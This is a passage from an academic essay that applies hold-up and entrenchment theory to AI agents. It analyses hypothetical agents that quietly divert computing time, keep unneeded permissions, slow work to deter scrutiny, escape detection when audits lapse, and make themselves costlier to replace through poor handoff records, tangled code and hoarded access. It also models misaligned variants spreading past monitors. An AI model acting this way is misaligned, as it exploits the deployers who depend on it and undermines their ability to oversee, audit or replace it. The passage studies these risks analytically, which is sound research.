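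Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it is useful for its goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The theorem does not show that an agent will pursue what is useful to it, because an agent acts on the values it has, and other ways of assigning its rewards matter only if training could easily have produced them. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could in principle have had the opposite values, but that does not make both sets of values equally likely.

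He also questions the method of counting states. Suppose designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent could only count sheep. By Turner and colleagues' method, most assignments of rewards would favour entering the network. If the method is a good guide to behaviour, designers could easily remove the danger this way. But if a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are equivalent, counting states does little to predict what agents will do.

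Thorstad also points out that language models understand moral reasons well. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, it said no. Its answer to such an extreme hypothetical is weak evidence about whether an agent would take spare computing time.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the thesis. He defines power as the range of outcomes, and of chances of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one option lets an agent do everything another option allows and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. Staying switched on is usually such an option, since the agent could still choose to do nothing. Getting free information is another, because the agent can ignore it. In an idealised case where a resource would help the agent whatever its goal, the agent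 would almost certainly choose to have more of it.

Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict them all without some knowledge of the agent's goals. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half and leaves the others at a sixth each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should take the first option, while an agent that only wants to achieve one outcome should take the second. The thesis is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, but a firm's billing agent has no such chance. *The Veto Variable*, a 2026 defence of the thesis, concedes that an argument which gives only the direction of a preference, and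 not its strength, establishes an incentive but doesn't yield a prediction.

Thorstad is mainly concerned with AI systems permanently disempowering humanity, but hold-up requires much less. The convergence argument is most plausible for gains that an agent can take without giving anything up or running any risk, such as keeping a permission that nobody has asked it to return. It gives little guidance on whether an agent would risk detection to get more. Even for risk-free gains, the argument depends on how training has shaped the agent's goals, and Tarsney does not claim that real agents' goals resemble random ones.

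An agent may also take things without seeking power in general. Pinter's agent diverts computing time because it values a test score. Oberman's adviser builds reliance when that raises the approval it receives in later rounds. In one of his worked examples, the adviser's best strategy is to build reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen, even though the reward is the same.

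### When the gain is not money

When a publisher cuts the rent on a printing press, the owner can see the missing money in its accounts, but a gain in kind may look like an ordinary business expense. Alchian and Kessel noted that a regulator could hardly tell whether a utility's pleasant but expensive employees were worth their pay, partly because there was no competing firm for comparison. A deployer has the same difficulty with its computing bill. The bill lists the hours the agent used but not the hours the work required, and it doesn't show unnecessary permissions at all.

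Gains in kind are also hard to return. A court can order a publisher to repay money, but nobody can give back last month's processor-hours, and deleting a copied file does not undo what the agent has done with it. The deployer cannot easily buy back control either. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the two sides never renegotiate who decides, because the agent does not respond to money and the principal has nothing else to offer. A deployer might offer its agent extra computing time in exchange for accepting more review, but only if it knew the agent valued the computing time more than avoiding the review.

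With the press, every dollar the publisher gained was a dollar the owner lost. The two amounts no longer match when the gain is not money. Alchian and Kessel observed that managers get less satisfaction from a dollar they can spend only on the office than from one they can spend on anything, so the firm typically loses more than its manager gains. With an AI agent, either the gain or the loss could be larger, if the two can be compared at all. Processors that would have stood idle may be very useful to the agent and cost the deployer almost nothing. A root key may greatly increase the deployer's risk even if the agent never logs in with it and so gets no use from it.

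The $8,000 a month that the deployer would lose by switching therefore limits the deployer's losses, but the agent's gain could be much larger or smaller. An agent that used only idle processors could run them every night without giving the deployer a reason to switch. But if the deployer estimated the monthly risk from an extra root key at $9,000 and had no cheaper way to remove it, replacing the agent would be worthwhile even if the agent had never used the key.

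## Can hold-up happen when nobody reopens the terms?

A textbook hold-up begins with a demand. For example, Publisher B announces that it will pay less for the press, or the peach pickers refuse to work for less than a certain sum. An AI agent that runs its own jobs on the deployer's processors makes no demand, and its price and instructions stay the same. If hold-up required a demand, the agent's conduct could count as cheating but not as hold-up.

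Economists have not always limited hold-up to cases where someone reopens the terms. Benjamin Klein, one of the three economists who defined the appropriable quasi-rent in 1978, later argued that a party can hold up the other by using the existing terms. Bolton, in *Covenant of Good Faith & The Economics of Contracts*, quotes Klein's description of parties who do this by having a court enforce the contract as written. A detailed contract will be wrong for some circumstances, and whichever party the mistake favours can insist on it. Klein applies this argument to Fisher Body in *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*. On his disputed account, Fisher Body took advantage of General Motors' existing obligation to buy from it, and General Motors would have liked to reopen the terms.

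Klein (1996) explains when a party will exploit its partner in this way. Courts enforce some of what the parties agreed, and the parties keep to the rest because they fear losing the relationship. A supplier that expects to earn $100,000 from a customer's future orders will pass up any chance to exploit the customer for less than that. If the market changes and the chance is worth $150,000, the supplier does better to take it. Klein calls the conditions under which neither side gains by cheating the "self-enforcing range", and he expects hold-ups when market changes move a relationship outside it. An AI agent's relationship with its deployer could leave that range without any change in the market. As the deployer comes to depend on the agent, it becomes less likely to replace it, so the agent has less to lose by taking something.

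### What $20,000 a month of dependence allows

Suppose a firm runs its customer service through an AI agent that is worth $100,000 a month when it takes nothing. The best alternative would be worth $90,000. Switching would cost $240,000 in rebuilt integrations, retraining and lost work, and the firm expects to need an agent for another 24 months. Its replacement cost is

($100,000 − $90,000) + ($240,000 ÷ 24) = $20,000 a month

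As in the earlier $8,000 example, the firm's ability to switch limits how much the agent can visibly take. If the agent spends $19,000 worth of computing time a month on its own purposes, the firm still gets $81,000 from it, compared with $80,000 from a replacement after switching costs. If the agent spends $21,000 worth, the firm gets only $79,000 and will switch.

The limit also depends on the firm's plans. A firm that intended to close its customer service in a year would have to spread the $240,000 over only 12 months. Replacement would cost it $30,000 a month, so it would put up with more.

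Some of the $20,000 may not be a quasi-rent. If the incumbent is $10,000 a month better because the firm has tuned its workflows to it, that difference comes from a specific investment and is a quasi-rent. But if the incumbent was already $10,000 a month better before the firm built anything, it could have taken that much from the start, and only the other $10,000 would be open to hold-up.

Detection, rather than replacement cost, limits hidden taking. If the agent takes $35,000 a month unnoticed, the firm gets $65,000 and would be $15,000 better off with a replacement, but it has no reason to look for one. A firm whose monthly results vary by $5,000 for ordinary reasons will probably miss a loss of $3,000, and one that never measures the agent's results could miss a loss of $30,000.

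Dependence also makes detection less likely. Suppose an audit costs $5,000 and the firm expects it to show that the agent is taking about $15,000 a month. If the only remedy is to replace the agent, the audit is a waste of money because the firm would keep the agent anyway. Taking money secretly is also less risky for the agent. A firm that could switch for free would replace the agent on discovering this, but this firm would keep it as long as it took less than $20,000 a month.

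An agent might end up with part of that $20,000 in three ways. In tacit bargaining, the agent and the deployer each act on how they expect the other to react. In one-sided taking, the deployer sees the agent take a share but tolerates it because replacement would cost more. In selection, deployers keep the systems that take tolerable amounts and replace the others, so systems that take moderate amounts become more common without anyone planning it.

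### Tacit bargaining in a tobacco factory

An agent might work quickly when managers accept its plans and slowly when they question them. The managers may then stop asking questions, even though the agent never proposed that exchange. Bargaining theory can cover a case like this because it requires no explicit negotiation, only that each side's actions affect the other, as Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*.

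The sociologist Michel Crozier described something similar among people in the French state tobacco monopoly. *L'analyse stratégique crozérienne et la nouvelle approche des intérêts* (Kuty, 1997) describes the case in detail. The monopoly ran 14 factories under minute regulations from Paris. Each workshop had about a dozen maintenance workers and between 60 and 120 production workers, four fifths of them women. Paris set the output norms, seniority decided who worked at which machine, and nobody could rise from one group into another. Crozier expected a calm workplace with little left to argue about, but he found a good deal of hostility.

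The regulations could not specify when a machine would break down or how long a repair would take. Only the maintenance workers were allowed to do repairs. Some workshop heads might have been just as capable, but the maintenance workers fiercely opposed their help and cited the regulations. If output fell below 85 percent of the norm, management docked the production workers' pay, even when a breakdown had caused the shortfall. The production workers therefore depended on the maintenance workers' goodwill far more than on that of the workshop heads, who were officially in charge. The maintenance workers also hid the machines' plans and taught one another their methods on the job. Crozier concluded that the maintenance workers held the power in the factory, a finding that became famous in France.

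The interviews suggest that people were careful about what they said. Three quarters of the production workers said they got on well with their own maintenance worker, but fewer had a good opinion of maintenance workers in general. A third of the workshop heads refused to answer a question about the maintenance workers' competence. But about half of the maintenance workers were openly scathing about the workshop heads, and some saw no use for them.

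Crozier argues in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization* that when almost everything in an organisation is predictable, whoever controls one of the few remaining uncertainties has power over everybody it affects. Tighter regulation makes experts more independent, as long as nobody can reduce their own work to rules. Subordinates also bargain with their obedience. They "tacitly agree to play the management game", but use it to keep management out of their affairs. French public employees sometimes went on strike by following every regulation to the letter, which paralysed the work and showed managers how much they relied on cooperation that no rule required.

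An AI agent could be in the maintenance workers' position if it were the only one that understood how a firm's billing system fitted together. By automating and documenting everything else, the firm might become more dependent on the agent. But the agent would have to remain useful, just as the maintenance workers would have had little to bargain with if they had never repaired anything. Crozier and Friedberg (1980) observe in *Actors and Systems* that a player who wants to go on profiting from a game has to help keep it going.

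Crozier's case is good evidence that people can use others' dependence on them to gain autonomy without asking for it. It is weaker evidence of hold-up in the economists' sense, because the accounts do not include an estimate of what that autonomy was worth, and because the monopoly had the same repair rule in every factory, so we cannot see whether the maintenance workers would have lost their power if others could do the repairs. They were also the union leaders, and men in a mostly female workforce, either of which could explain some of their influence. Crozier acknowledged that his data were specifically French.

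### Shading

Most of what the maintenance workers could withhold was effort that no contract could enforce. Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, call withholding such effort "shading". They distinguish perfunctory performance, which keeps to the letter of a contract, from consummate performance, which keeps to its spirit. A court can establish whether a caterer served food at a wedding, but not whether she took care over the cake. She can also refuse to talk through the host's last-minute worries, though that conversation would take her little effort and matter a great deal to the host.

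In Hart and Moore's model people shade when they get less than they feel entitled to, and they feel entitled to the best outcome that their contract allows. Suppose the contract lets the host choose a fee between $10,000 and $14,000, and the host chooses $10,000. The caterer's grievance is the difference, $4,000. She then shades until the host has lost

θ × $4,000

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how willing and able she is to retaliate. If θ is 0.5, the host saves $4,000 on the fee and loses $2,000 in quality. A contract with a single fixed fee would have left her nothing to resent, but it could not have been adjusted if circumstances changed.

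Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in an experimental paper also called *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested the idea on 328 students in Zurich. Each session had 15 rounds, and in every round the computer formed new groups of two buyers and two sellers. A buyer first chose between a rigid contract, which fixed the price in advance, and a flexible one, which let the buyer set the price later, anywhere between a floor and 140 points. The sellers then competed for the contract in an auction that set the fixed price or the floor, with a minimum of 35 points. From then on the buyer had to deal with the winner.

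The seller's production cost was 20 points with 80 percent probability and 80 points otherwise. At the higher cost, only a flexible contract allowed a price that made trade worthwhile. Finally, the seller chose the quality. Normal quality was worth 140 points to the buyer and low quality 100. Low quality cost the seller 5 points more, so a seller who cared only about money would never have chosen it.

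Under rigid contracts, sellers delivered normal quality 94 percent of the time. Under flexible contracts with the lower production cost, they did so only 75 percent of the time, although buyers paid them an average of 51 points instead of 41. When the price was close to the minimum, sellers delivered normal quality less than 60 percent of the time. Some sellers evidently gave up 5 points to reduce a stingy buyer's payoff by 40.

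Two variations suggest that entitlement was the reason. In one, Fehr and colleagues lowered the ceiling of the flexible contract from 140 to 95 points, which left only one possible price when production was expensive. Sellers then delivered normal quality in 95 percent of those cases, up from 70 percent. In the other, they replaced the auction with a random draw. Sellers under rigid contracts then delivered normal quality in 84 percent of cases, down from 94 percent, even though the prices came from the same range. Sellers seem to have accepted a low price more readily when competition had produced it.

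Shading reduced the sellers' own earnings, but they gained from the way buyers reacted to the possibility of it. Sellers in this experiment had no way to ask for more money, but buyers still paid more than the floor in 75 percent of the flexible contracts with low production costs. Sellers earned an average of 29.8 points from these contracts, against 20.4 from rigid ones. Buyers did about equally well at any price from 35 to 54 points because higher prices brought better quality. Generosity may explain some of the extra money, but this looks a lot like tacit bargaining, with surplus moving to the sellers under terms that nobody reopened.

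People still seem to shade when they can talk or renegotiate. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder found in a later experiment (*How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?*) that the central mechanism persisted in both cases.

None of this is a direct test of hold-up. Nobody in the Zurich experiment made a specific investment, and buyers could not change sellers after the auction, so we can't tell whether the sellers' gains would have vanished if buyers could have switched freely. Similarly, Hart and Moore's host has no time to find another caterer a week before the wedding, although neither side has invested much in the other.

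AI agents are also unlikely to shade for the same reason as people. Shading depends on resentment, and in Yao and colleagues' experiment the AI sellers stuck more closely to textbook self-interest than human sellers had. But an agent could do perfunctory work without any grievance. If careful work used computing time that the agent could put to another purpose, the agent would gain by skimping, whereas the students lost money by shading.

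### Taking that the deployer tolerates

Unlike tacit bargaining, one-sided taking does not require the agent's behaviour to respond to what the deployer is likely to do. Suppose the customer-service agent runs $15,000 worth of unnecessary tests every month. The managers see the tests on the computing bill and grumble about them, but they pay because replacing the agent would cost $20,000 a month. The agent may have no information about the firm's alternatives, and it would run the same tests at any firm.

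In this case, replacement cost affects how long the taking lasts, not how much the agent takes. The agent runs $15,000 worth of tests whether replacing it would cost the firm $16,000 a month or $60,000. If a better alternative reduced the replacement cost to $10,000, the firm would switch and the taking would end. Similarly, Klein and colleagues pointed out that it is generally cheaper for a company to get rid of a cheating employee than a cheating franchisee, who runs their own business under the company's name. One would expect companies to put up with more from their franchisees.

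A deployer can be held up even if it sees the taking, decides the agent is still worth the higher price, and carries on. The press owner likewise goes on printing after the publisher cuts the rental. People who have been held up usually accept the new terms because by then they are better off accepting. It is fairer to compare those terms with what they would have agreed to before they invested. A firm that had known about the $15,000 at the outset might have chosen another agent, or built its workflows so that it could change agents more cheaply.

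### Selection without a plan

Suppose that many firms use agents whose visible taking is spread evenly between nothing and $40,000 a month, and that no agent changes its behaviour. Firms with a replacement cost of $20,000 get rid of the agents that take more than that, and the ones they keep take $10,000 on average. If the replacement cost were $4,000, the average would be $2,000. If a firm could switch at no cost to an equally good agent that took nothing, it would not keep any of the takers for long. Firms lose more when they are more dependent, as they would if the agents were shrewd bargainers, although none of these agents is bargaining.

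This kind of selection removes the greediest agents but does nothing to make the others greedier. For that, taking would have to help an agent spread. Mohseni models this possibility for AI systems and humanity as a whole. In the model, variants of an AI multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves humans a share *x* of its resources, and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability *q* and remove a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if

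σ × *q* < *x*

Suppose aligned variants leave 20 percent of their resources to humans, and misaligned variants lose 30 percent of theirs when caught. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants, the expected loss is 15 percent and the misaligned variants spread. If monitors catch 80 percent, the expected loss is 24 percent and they die out. But the monitors might be AIs from the same population, in which case they would become less reliable as misaligned variants became more common. With these figures, the misaligned variants would die out if they made up less than a sixth of the population and take over if they made up more.

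Mohseni's assumption about growth fits a single firm badly. Managers decide how many copies of an agent to run, and an agent's heavy use of computing time does not lead them to run more. The assumption is more plausible if taking resources makes the agent look better. For example, a firm that chose its agents by test scores would keep and copy one that diverted computing time to passing tests, as Pinter's agent did. Mohseni also counts the loss of customers as a sanction. Locked-in customers seldom leave, so that sanction should be weakest where replacement costs are highest. But these are results from models, and there is much less evidence for this kind of selection than for tacit bargaining among people.

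### Telling hold-up from shirking

Shirking, such as a lazy contractor's poor work, yields an agency rent from the first day. Economists class it under moral hazard, which means taking less care because somebody else bears the consequences. Klein's 1996 paper distinguishes hold-ups from moral hazard and from opportunism in general. A practical test for hold-up by an AI agent has three conditions. What the agent takes must depend on a sunk specific investment, rise with replacement cost, and vanish if replacement cost is zero. Replacement cost includes any loss from using a worse agent. In the customer-service example, the firm would still lose $10,000 a month by moving to a worse agent, even if somebody else paid the $240,000.

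Suppose an agent takes $6,000 a month when it first arrives at a firm. Two years later, after the firm has rebuilt its work around the agent, the agent takes $18,000 a month. A competitor then releases an equally good agent that works with the same integrations, and the first agent goes back to taking $6,000. The $6,000 it took throughout is an agency rent, and the other $12,000 is hold-up.

The fall after a competitor arrives is better evidence of hold-up than the rise over the two years before. During those two years the managers will probably have relaxed their reviews and widened the agent's permissions, perhaps only because they had come to trust it, and this would have increased ordinary shirking too. A competitor's arrival lowers the cost of replacing the agent almost overnight without changing the reviews or permissions. But an agent that had not heard of the competitor might carry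 on as before until the managers threatened to replace it.

Tacit bargaining can pass this test in full if the agent's behaviour changes with the deployer's alternatives. One-sided taking passes in a weaker sense, because a lower replacement cost ends the taking but does not reduce it beforehand. Selection passes only across many deployers, because any single agent takes the same amount throughout.

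Taking that the firm doesn't notice is mostly not hold-up, because it doesn't depend on the firm being locked in. A firm that does not know it is losing $35,000 a month will not switch even if switching is free. Such losses are agency rents, except for whatever the agent takes because a locked-in firm has given up on audits.

Plain waste can also pass the test. Firms keep inefficient software for years because it would be expensive to replace, so surviving waste also rises with replacement cost, even if no individual program becomes more wasteful. The test therefore also requires evidence that the agent is pursuing the surplus it takes. To look for this, the deployer could offer the agent a method that does the same work with half the computing time. A merely inefficient agent should adopt the method, while one that had been using the surplus for something else would be more likely to find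 fault with it, or to adopt it and fill the spare hours with new tests.

### Whether "hold-up" is the right word

The word "hold-up" suggests deliberate robbery. Economists define it by who gains and who loses, without reference to anyone's state of mind, but the people in their examples do act on purpose. Tacit bargaining by an AI agent is close enough to these examples to be called hold-up, because the agent takes more when the deployer is more dependent. The term fits less well for an agent that would take the same amount from anyone, and even less well for selection, where the pattern comes from the deployers' own decisions. "Appropriation of a quasi-rent" describes both more accurately, as long as the agent has some use for what it takes. The distinction matters in practice because a threat of replacement might restrain an agent that responds to its deployer's options, but an agent that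 doesn't respond to them will stop only when somebody actually replaces or alters it.

A loss that nobody foresaw fits the idea of hold-up more easily. Klein and colleagues defined opportunism in 1978 as an *unanticipated* failure to honour a contract, and the press owner in their example expected good faith, "possibly naively". A deployer surprised by its agent's behaviour is in the same position. The assumption that investors foresee hold-up and invest less came mainly from later theorists. Peter Klein's *That Great Klein (1996) Paper* (2009) finds a middle position in his namesake's work. Farsighted people deliberately leave gaps in their contracts because closing them would cost more than it was worth, so hold-ups can still occur. A deployer might reason similarly when it lets an agent decide how to merge ten thousand customer records instead of writing a rule for each case.

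Firms that foresee hold-up can incur other costs besides underinvestment. Klein and colleagues expected a wary publisher to pay for a standby press it would not otherwise need and to hold larger stocks. Firms that do not expect their AI agents to take anything will not take such precautions. Economists therefore could not infer hold-up from precautions, as they did from the long coal contracts, and would have to look for evidence in what the agents do.

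## Can the agent make itself costlier to replace?

Hold-up theory usually treats the cost of replacing a partner as determined by the technology or by what the investor chose to buy. A printing press, for example, is expensive to move no matter who rents it. In the earlier example, the $20,000 monthly cost of replacing the customer-service agent was likewise fixed. But an agent that writes its deployer's integrations, keeps the records and decides how the work fits together has some influence over its replacement cost, and raising that cost would also raise the amount the agent could take.

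### Managers who make themselves indispensable

*Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) describes how people make themselves costlier to replace at work. A secretary can keep files that nobody else can follow, and a plant manager can always be halfway through a project that only he can finish. Chief executives can do this on a larger scale by favouring manager-specific investments, which are worth more under their own management than under anybody else's.

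In their model, a manager invests an amount *I* of the shareholders' money, at a price *p* per unit. Before his pay, the firm is then worth

α₁ × *B*(*I*) − *p* × *I*

where α₁ measures his skill at running this kind of investment and *B*(*I*) is the profit it brings per unit of skill. The best available replacement has a lower skill, α₂. Nobody can recover the money once the manager has spent it, so a board that later considers replacing him compares only the profits still to come. By dismissing him it would lose

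(α₁ − α₂) × *B*(*I*)

This gap grows with *I*. The manager negotiates his pay, perquisites and freedom of action after the investment, and he gets more of each when the gap is wider.

Shareholders want the chief executive to stop investing when another dollar would only just earn back its cost. Investing slightly more costs them almost nothing but widens his advantage over a replacement, so he goes further. One of Shleifer and Vishny's examples is a railroad with spare cash that should go to shareholders as a dividend. Suppose a $100 million track upgrade would bring in $95 million under the present chief executive but only $75 million under the best replacement. The upgrade loses $5 million and makes him $20 million more valuable than his rival. If he can turn half of that advantage into pay and latitude, he gains $10 million and shareholders lose $15 million. If he owns 1 percent of the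 shares, he bears $150,000 of that loss.

Shleifer and Vishny's managers invest too much because somebody else pays, unlike investors who fear hold-up, who invest too little. The managers can waste much more than they gain. An AI agent owns no shares, so it would have even less reason to limit the waste.

Manager-specific investments protect a manager only if they are hard to reverse. Extra staff give him little protection because his successor can dismiss them, but a specialised plant that would sell only at a heavy loss protects him well. Unwritten understandings also help him, because they often depend on his own reputation. Shleifer and Vishny mention that Steven Spielberg threatened to stop making films for Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left. Ross was one of the highest-paid chief executives in the United States.

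Shleifer and Vishny's model fits some evidence, such as the tendency of acquiring companies to lose market value when they announce a takeover. But they admit that it would be extremely difficult to rule out the simpler explanation that managers choose these projects because they enjoy them. If an AI agent writes complicated code, it is similarly hard to tell whether it does so to make itself costlier to replace or for some other reason.

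### Access as a source of power

In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argue that people can gain power in a firm without owning any of it if the firm gives them access to a critical resource, such as an important machine, idea or client. Those with access can specialise in working with the resource, which makes them hard to do without. Access can encourage specialisation better than ownership does, because it brings power only to people who make the right investment.

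Rajan and Zingales, in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, use the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi to illustrate the danger for owners. Institutional investors, worried about the agency's direction, tried to cut the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him. They had become used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him. Rajan and Zingales thought the directors should have paid attention much earlier to who reported to whom and who saw which clients.

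An AI agent cannot leave and take the clients with it, but people and systems can specialise around it in the same way. Suppose a firm gives one agent sole access to its billing database. Staff bring their billing questions to the agent, and other programs send it requests in the format it handles best. The firm can revoke the agent's access in a minute, but the staff routines and programs that have adapted to it would then stop working properly. Rajan and Zingales's argument for access is weaker here, since an AI agent may learn the database equally well whether or not it gains power by doing so.

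An agent can also accumulate permissions, for example by receiving access to one more system for each new project and keeping it when the project ends. This makes the agent costlier to replace mainly when the firm hasn't recorded why it granted each permission. With a list of 40 permissions and the reason for each, an administrator can set up a successor in an afternoon. Without the list, somebody must find out which permissions the work needs, and withdrawing the wrong one may break a process that nobody remembered.

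### Memory that does not transfer

Experiments have begun to measure what happens when one AI model takes over another's work. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave models chains of shopping tasks in which later purchases depended on earlier ones. Partway through, they switched models and gave the new one either the full record of its predecessor's work or a summary. They compared its success on the remaining tasks with its success when it had done all the earlier tasks itself. The figures below show the percentage of remaining tasks completed by a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and a larger one, Qwen3.5-27B.

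| Model finishing the work | With its own record | With the other's full record | With a summary of the other's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 62.1 | 28.7 | 37.0 |
| Small model | 12.9 | 47.5 | 10.7 |

A firm that upgraded from the small model to the larger one would still gain, going from 12.9 to 28.7 percent, but that is less than a third of the improvement expected from the two models' separate scores. Some of the shortfall came from the small model's earlier mistakes. When Choi and colleagues compared only runs in which both records had the same successes and failures, the larger model still lost 14.5 points. It had copied its predecessor's habits, such as searching for products with only a few words.

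The second row matters more for entrenchment. With the larger model's full record, the small model came much closer to the larger model's score, which made the larger model easier to replace. When the small model had only a summary written by the larger model, that benefit disappeared. An agent that decides what record to leave can therefore affect how well its successor does, though nothing suggests that the larger model wrote poor summaries on purpose.

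Goyal and Ray (2026) tested different kinds of record in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* They had two small open-weight models, Llama and Qwen, store 48 invented histories and then answer 160 questions about each. Qwen answered 47 percent correctly from its own free-form notes and 34 percent from Llama's. But Llama did about 10 percentage points better with Qwen's notes than with its own, so swapping notes did not lower accuracy on average. When both models had to store facts in a fixed format, it made almost no difference which model had written them.

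Most of the information missing from the free-form notes was lost when the model first wrote them. Rewriting the notes afterwards never brought the new model to 90 percent of the score it achieved with its own notes. With the original history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama never did, because it ran out of room for its output. This kind of dependence may therefore be very cheap to remove when the original record survives and the successor can use it.

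In programming, too, a replacement does worse when it takes over unfinished work than when it does the whole task itself. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), a stronger model that took over from a weaker one recovered 47 percent of the difference in quality between them for a pair of Claude models and 36 percent for a pair of GPT models. It did better without the weaker model's record of the work.

These three studies directly measure part of the cost of replacement by comparing a successor that inherits the work with one that does not. We cannot tell from their averages whether that cost rises the longer an agent stays. In Choi and colleagues' shopping tasks, swapping between two models of similar ability lowered performance by about two points or less, so a competent rival may face only a small penalty.

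### Worse code, or code that only one agent handles well

Code could tie a deployer to its agent more firmly than notes, since it may stay in use for years. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compares changes in open-source projects that adopted AI coding agents, mostly in mid-2025, with changes over the same period in similar projects that had not adopted one. Code complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by about 35 percent in 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI programming tools and by about 43 percent in 117 projects that already used them. Automatic warnings about possible faults rose by 18 and 19 percent respectively, although the 19 percent rise could be due to chance.

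The comparison adjusted for project size, so the rise in complexity isn't simply due to agents writing more code. However, complexity in the second group was already rising two months before the projects adopted an agent, so the agents may not have caused all of it.

Complexity raises replacement cost only if the incumbent agent handles it better than its replacement would. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the same condition determines whether an investment protects a manager. If tangled code adds $5,000 a month to maintenance costs whichever agent does the work, the deployer spends more, but replacing the incumbent costs no more than before. If it adds $1,000 a month with the incumbent and $5,000 with a newcomer, replacement cost rises by $4,000 a month. Agarwal and colleagues measured the code but did not compare how well different agents could work on it.

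Two other studies of AI-written code have the same limitation, because they give evidence of a maintenance burden that would fall on the incumbent as well as on a successor. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) follows 302,600 AI-written changes in 6,299 projects to see which of the problems they introduced remained in the latest version. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) finds that after the introduction of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, projects in the programming languages it supported best added 17.7 percent more lines of code, and their contributions needed 2.4 percent more rework.

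*Echoes of AI* (2025) comes closer to a test of replacement. In this randomised trial, developers worked by hand to modify code that other people had written with or without AI assistants. The trial found no reliable evidence that the AI-assisted code took more or less effort to change. The skill of the original developer mattered more. This counts against the idea that AI involvement automatically makes code hard to take over, but the assistants worked under a developer's direction. An agent that builds a whole system alone might leave others with less to help them understand it.

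### Skills that lapse

Replacement cost may also rise because people forget how to do the agent's work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. If skills fade without practice, people are more likely to lose the ability to carry out the work than the ability to plan it. However, these figures do not measure whether anyone's skills declined.

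Expertise still helped in these sessions. By Anthropic's strictest measure, novices succeeded in 15 percent of sessions, and people with at least intermediate knowledge of the subject in 28 to 33 percent. When something went wrong, experts recovered and succeeded in 15 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for novices. A firm whose staff lost this expertise would get less out of any agent, so the loss might not favour the incumbent agent. It would if the firm's best alternative was having its own staff do the work, or if only people who understood the work could guide a new agent through the changeover.

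### When taking breeds more dependence

An agent might use some of what it takes to become harder to replace. Let *R* be the monthly replacement cost and *a* the share of it that the agent takes. Each dollar taken raises *R* by *g* dollars. Meanwhile a fraction *d* of *R* disappears every month by itself, as rivals improve and old integrations fall out of use. Then

*R* next month = (1 − *d* + *g* × *a*) × *R*

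Suppose the customer-service agent starts with a replacement cost of $20,000 and takes half of it each month, and *d* is 0.1. If *g* is 0.1, the $10,000 the agent takes in the first month adds $1,000 to *R*, while decay removes $2,000. After twelve months, *R* has fallen to about $10,800. If *g* is 0.3, the same $10,000 adds $3,000, and after twelve months *R* has grown to about $35,900, so the agent takes almost $18,000 a month.

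Replacement cost stays level when *g* × *a* = *d*. If *g* is 0.3, the agent must take more than a third of *R* for *R* to grow. If *g* is 0.1, the agent would have to take all of *R* to keep it level, and the firm would then lose nothing by switching. *R* can therefore grow only if *g* is larger than *d*. None of the studies above measures *g*, which must depend on what the agent takes. Computing time spent on unnecessary tests adds nothing to *R*, but time spent creating undocumented links between the billing system and the customer records might add a good deal.

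The growth has to stop eventually. The firm can always do without an agent, so apart from the cost of winding the service down, *R* cannot exceed the $100,000 a month that the agent is worth. Growing at 5 percent a month, *R* would reach that limit in 33 months. The agent may also run out of things to tie to itself. In Oberman's model of advice, reliance grows only through the part of a person's behaviour that is still independent, and it levels off at η/(η + δ), where η is the growth rate of reliance and δ is its rate of decay. With the earlier figures of η = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, it levels off at 83 percent.

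A firm that foresees the growth may switch much earlier. Switching would cost it $480,000 over 24 months. If the agent took a steady $10,000 a month, staying would cost $240,000, so the firm would do better to keep the agent. If the amount started at $10,000 and grew by 5 percent a month, staying would cost about $445,000, only slightly less than switching. If the agent took 55 percent of *R* instead of half, staying would cost about $598,000, so the firm should switch at once, even though the agent never takes much more than half of the replacement cost in any month. To avoid replacement, an agent would therefore have to hold back more than in the static example, at least if the deployer is farsighted.

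### Entrenchment by design and as a by-product

An agent may become hard to replace without trying to. It may write unusual code because its training rewarded quick solutions, or keep poor notes because nobody asked for better ones. Oberman points out that people's abilities can fade through disuse even if the adviser has no incentive to encourage this. In the growth equation, dependence that builds through honest work has the same effect as a lower *d*. This dependence increases what an agent could take, but if the agent takes nothing, the deployer has an ordinary lock-in problem.

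An agent will deliberately entrench itself only if it cares about the future. In Oberman's worked example, building reliance lowers the adviser's approval now, so it is worthwhile only if the adviser values approval in the next round more than about 91 percent as much as approval in this one. An adviser that values it at 95 percent keeps building reliance until the person follows about 47 percent of its advice, then stops because further effort would gain too little. An agent whose goals end with the current task has no such reason to make itself harder to replace.

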